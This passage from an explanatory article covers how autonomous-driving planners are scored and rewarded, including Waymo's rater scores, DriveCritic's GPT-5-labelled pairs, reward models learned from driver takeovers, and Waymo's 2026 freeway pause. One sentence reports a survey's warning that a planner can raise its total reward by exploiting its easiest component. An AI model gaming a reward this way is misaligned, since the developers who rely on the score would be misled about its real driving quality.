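A car that reacts late and then brakes harder than necessary would get 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. Knox and colleagues' checks would expose a weakness in this scale. If a rater follows the rules literally, a trajectory whose only fault is a collision scores 8, above the minimum of 6 for a safe and feasible trajectory. A collision will often involve other faults, but the difference in score between a crash and clumsy driving then depends on the rater's discretion.

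People scored trajectories for 1,984 recordings, 479 in the validation set and 1,505 in the test set, and gave 5,952 scores in total. Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million driverless miles, so there is one scored recording for every 137,000 miles. Waymo made this dataset for outside researchers, so the company may well have many more scores of its own.

Selecting moments in this way makes human scoring much more practical. If rare situations also made up 0.03 per cent of the driverless miles, they would cover about 81,000 miles, or roughly a million 20-second recordings at 15 miles an hour. If each recording took ten minutes to score, a team of 81 people could score them all in a working year, whereas one person labelling every decision would need more than 16,000 years without sleep. But this depends on the search finding the right 0.03 per cent.

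### Grading a path that nobody has rated

A new trajectory will almost never match one of the three exactly, so Xu and colleagues grade it by its distance from them. They compare positions three and five seconds ahead. For a car that starts at 40 kilometres an hour or more, the new path keeps the full human score if, after five seconds, it is within 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthways of the rated one. After three seconds the limits are 1 metre and 4 metres, and at walking pace they are half as large. Outside the limits, the score becomes

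human score × 0.1^(distance ÷ limit − 1)

using whichever direction gives the larger ratio. Suppose a path stays close to a trajectory rated 10 for the first three seconds but is 2.7 metres to one side of it after five. The second score is 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.2. If the other two rated trajectories are far away, the average is (10 + 3.2) ÷ 2 = 6.6. Any result below 4 counts as 4.

This *Rater Feedback Score* allows for several good ways to handle a situation, but it discards some of the raters' judgements. A path that closely follows a trajectory rated 2 gets a score of 4, the same as a path that resembles none of the three rated trajectories and might be good. The limits are also loose for a junction, where a car waiting at the line can be 7 metres from one standing in the oncoming lane.

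Researchers have already used the score as a reward. Poutine, a driving model trained this way, scored 7.99 on the test set. AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path, scored 7.56. Reinforcement learning improved the two models by different amounts, and Xu and colleagues attribute most of that difference to the reward, although the models had also learned from different driving data. Waymo has published human scores for only the 479 validation recordings, so fewer than 1,500 public scores were available for such a reward.

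### A person labels the test and a language model labels the training data

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the trained human drivers in NAVSIM's test recordings scored an average of 0.90 out of 1 on EPDMS, losing most of their points for progress and lane keeping. The lane-keeping check fails any car that is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, even if it is passing a stopped van.

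Song and colleagues, several of whom work at the chip-maker Nvidia, collected 5,730 pairs of trajectories from situations like this. Each pair contained the human driver's path and an alternative that did better on one of the disputed measures. One researcher chose the better path in all 1,166 test pairs. Nobody judged the 4,564 training pairs individually:

- For 2,626 pairs that involved a choice between progress and lane keeping, the label was always the human driver's path. In the test pairs of this kind, the researcher had preferred that path 91.7 per cent of the time.
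- For 1,938 pairs that differed in progress, GPT-5 chose, following instructions drawn from the researcher's guidelines. It agreed with the researcher on 82 per cent of test pairs.

If those rates also hold for the training pairs, about 570 labels, or one in eight, differ from what the researcher would have chosen.

A vision-language model trained on these labels agreed with the researcher on 76.0 per cent of the test pairs. EPDMS agreed on only 41.4 per cent, but the pairs came from situations where it tends to fail, so this figure is weak evidence of how it performs in ordinary driving. Always choosing the human driver's path would have matched 78.2 per cent of the labels, although the model's input did not directly identify that path. When Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two paths, the model's choice changed for about 18 per cent of the pairs.

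They suggest using such a judge to train driving policies, but did not try it. The judge would first need labels from more people, because with a single rater nobody can tell whether it has learned good driving or one person's taste. Even with two raters, the policy in *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) picked up their preference for self-sacrifice in imagined collisions.

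### What engineers can learn from a takeover

Drivers of partly automated cars give feedback without being asked when they take the controls. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, collected 11,162 takeovers from production cars in three Chinese cities. The cars saved the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after each takeover. About 36 per cent of the takeovers concerned navigation, 34 per cent lane changes and 22 per cent obstacles.

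Ren and colleagues used these recordings to train a *scorer*, a reward model for trajectories, rather than to copy the drivers, who sometimes intervene too late or for no good reason. They treated every moment in the six seconds before a takeover as a negative example. This gave them labels for a tenth of each recording, or roughly 400,000 of the four million frames, without anyone having to answer queries.

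A negative example shows that something was wrong with the recorded path but not what the car should have done. The scorer therefore compares the path with a kind of average over many alternatives:

loss = log(1 + exp(score of recorded path − average score of alternatives))

This is the same logistic loss that engineers use to compare two clips, with the average alternative as the winner. The scorer also learns from normal driving and from what drivers did after taking over, with the path closest to the recorded one treated as the right choice.

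The alternatives include the car's own 32 planned paths, random variations on them, and the driver's correction shifted 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier to make up for a late reaction. If a driver swerved round a road sweeper at the last moment, one alternative begins the same swerve two seconds sooner. Some of these shifted paths leave the road, so the scorer has to choose among them.

Within the six-second window, the method replaced the recorded path with a better-scoring one about a third of the time. The driving model then learned to imitate the new paths. Ren and colleagues tested it in simulations reconstructed from other takeovers:

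| Training | All 587 situations | Left turns across traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model already in the cars) | 70.9% | 42.6% |
| Copying the recorded paths | 75.3% | 63.8% |
| Training the planner directly on the scorer | 77.3% | 70.2% |
| Imitating paths chosen by the scorer | 81.6% | 72.3% |

The left-turn results correspond to 20 successes out of 47 before training and 34 afterwards, so they are encouraging but imprecise. Training the planner directly on the scorer did worse overall than imitating selected paths. Ren and colleagues suspect that the planner moved towards trajectories unlike those the scorer had learned from, a problem known as distribution shift. Success meant a valid path with no collision, and the surrounding traffic followed its recorded movements, so the test did not measure courtesy.

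A takeover is good evidence that the driver did not want the car to continue, but much weaker evidence about any particular action before it. Suppose a car approaches a junction properly for four seconds, pulls out into a gap that is too small, and the driver brakes two seconds later. The six-second window marks the whole approach as negative, although the car's only mistake was pulling out. Recordings of similar approaches that ended well can correct this, but only if there are enough of them. A takeover may also follow faultless driving, for example when the car is about to miss its exit.

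When a safety driver doesn't take over, the meaning is as ambiguous as a trainer's silence. The driver may have let a rude turn pass because someone else braked for it. Drivers also differ in how readily they take over. Knox and colleagues point out that cautious safety drivers can make a car look worse when it is measured by distance between takeovers and better when it is measured by distance between collisions. Takeover labels also disappear once the technology works well enough to run a taxi with no one at the wheel.

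### How far learned rewards have spread

Yang and colleagues' July 2026 survey describes rule-based rewards as widely used on standard benchmarks, because they need few resources and are easy to reproduce. Learned reward models are also common in research, usually for qualities that are hard to put into rules. But these models often learn from something other than human judgements. Of the nine systems that the survey names as examples, three clearly started from human responses: choices between trajectories, bodily reactions and brain signals. The reward model in another, IRL-VLA, learned to approximate EPDMS, a driving score calculated by formula.

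The word "preference" can be misleading in the same way. In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a program sorts trajectories into desirable, undesirable and intermediate by combining the PDMS components with similarity to expert driving. Such labels can improve a planner's choices, but they cannot add a human concern that the rules omit.

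Other methods skip the reward model. *Direct preference optimisation*, for example, makes the policy more likely to produce the preferred trajectory of a pair and less likely to produce the rejected one. This saves a step, but engineers have no separate reward model to test before training the policy.

Yang and colleagues report that researchers usually set the weights for combining rewards by hand, and warn that a planner can raise its total by exploiting whichever part is easiest. Many methods compare several trajectories for the same scene and reinforce those that score above the group's average. The planner learns little from this on an empty road, where every trajectory scores about the same. Rare and difficult scenes are therefore valuable for training as well as for testing.

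Company publications give some of the details. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 explains its decisions in words, and its reward penalises explanations that do not match what the car did. In the takeover study, a learned scorer improved a model that already runs in production cars, but the researchers tested the improved version only in simulation. Waymo's paper describes how people score trajectories for a public benchmark, but not the reward for its own taxis. Yang and colleagues add that tests on real vehicles are scarce, and hard to compare because the cars, sensors and situations differ.

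### Fewer crashes and a closed freeway

Waymo's results on the road are much better documented than its rewards. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, Fortune reported that November.

Nobody scored the hundreds of billions of decisions in those miles, so a car can become very safe without a label for every action. The comparison doesn't show how much of that safety comes from learned rewards, because it measures the whole system, including the sensors, the maps and Waymo's choice of where to drive. Waymo also did the analysis itself.

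On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, but paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week.

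Because nobody was hurt, these events would not have changed the injury-crash figures. PDMS might have missed them too, since a closed lane still looks drivable if the map does not include the closure. A human rater would probably have taken off points for breaking the law, but only if they had been shown the situation.

Waymo's researchers had already anticipated this kind of situation, as their search rules from 2025 include construction that closes a route and emergency vehicles that block the road. But the recordings in a category cannot cover every version of it, and a closure on a fast road, with patrol cars holding back the traffic, is very different from roadworks on a city street. Engineers can now use the November recordings as examples of what not to do, but they have those recordings only because the cars made the mistake.
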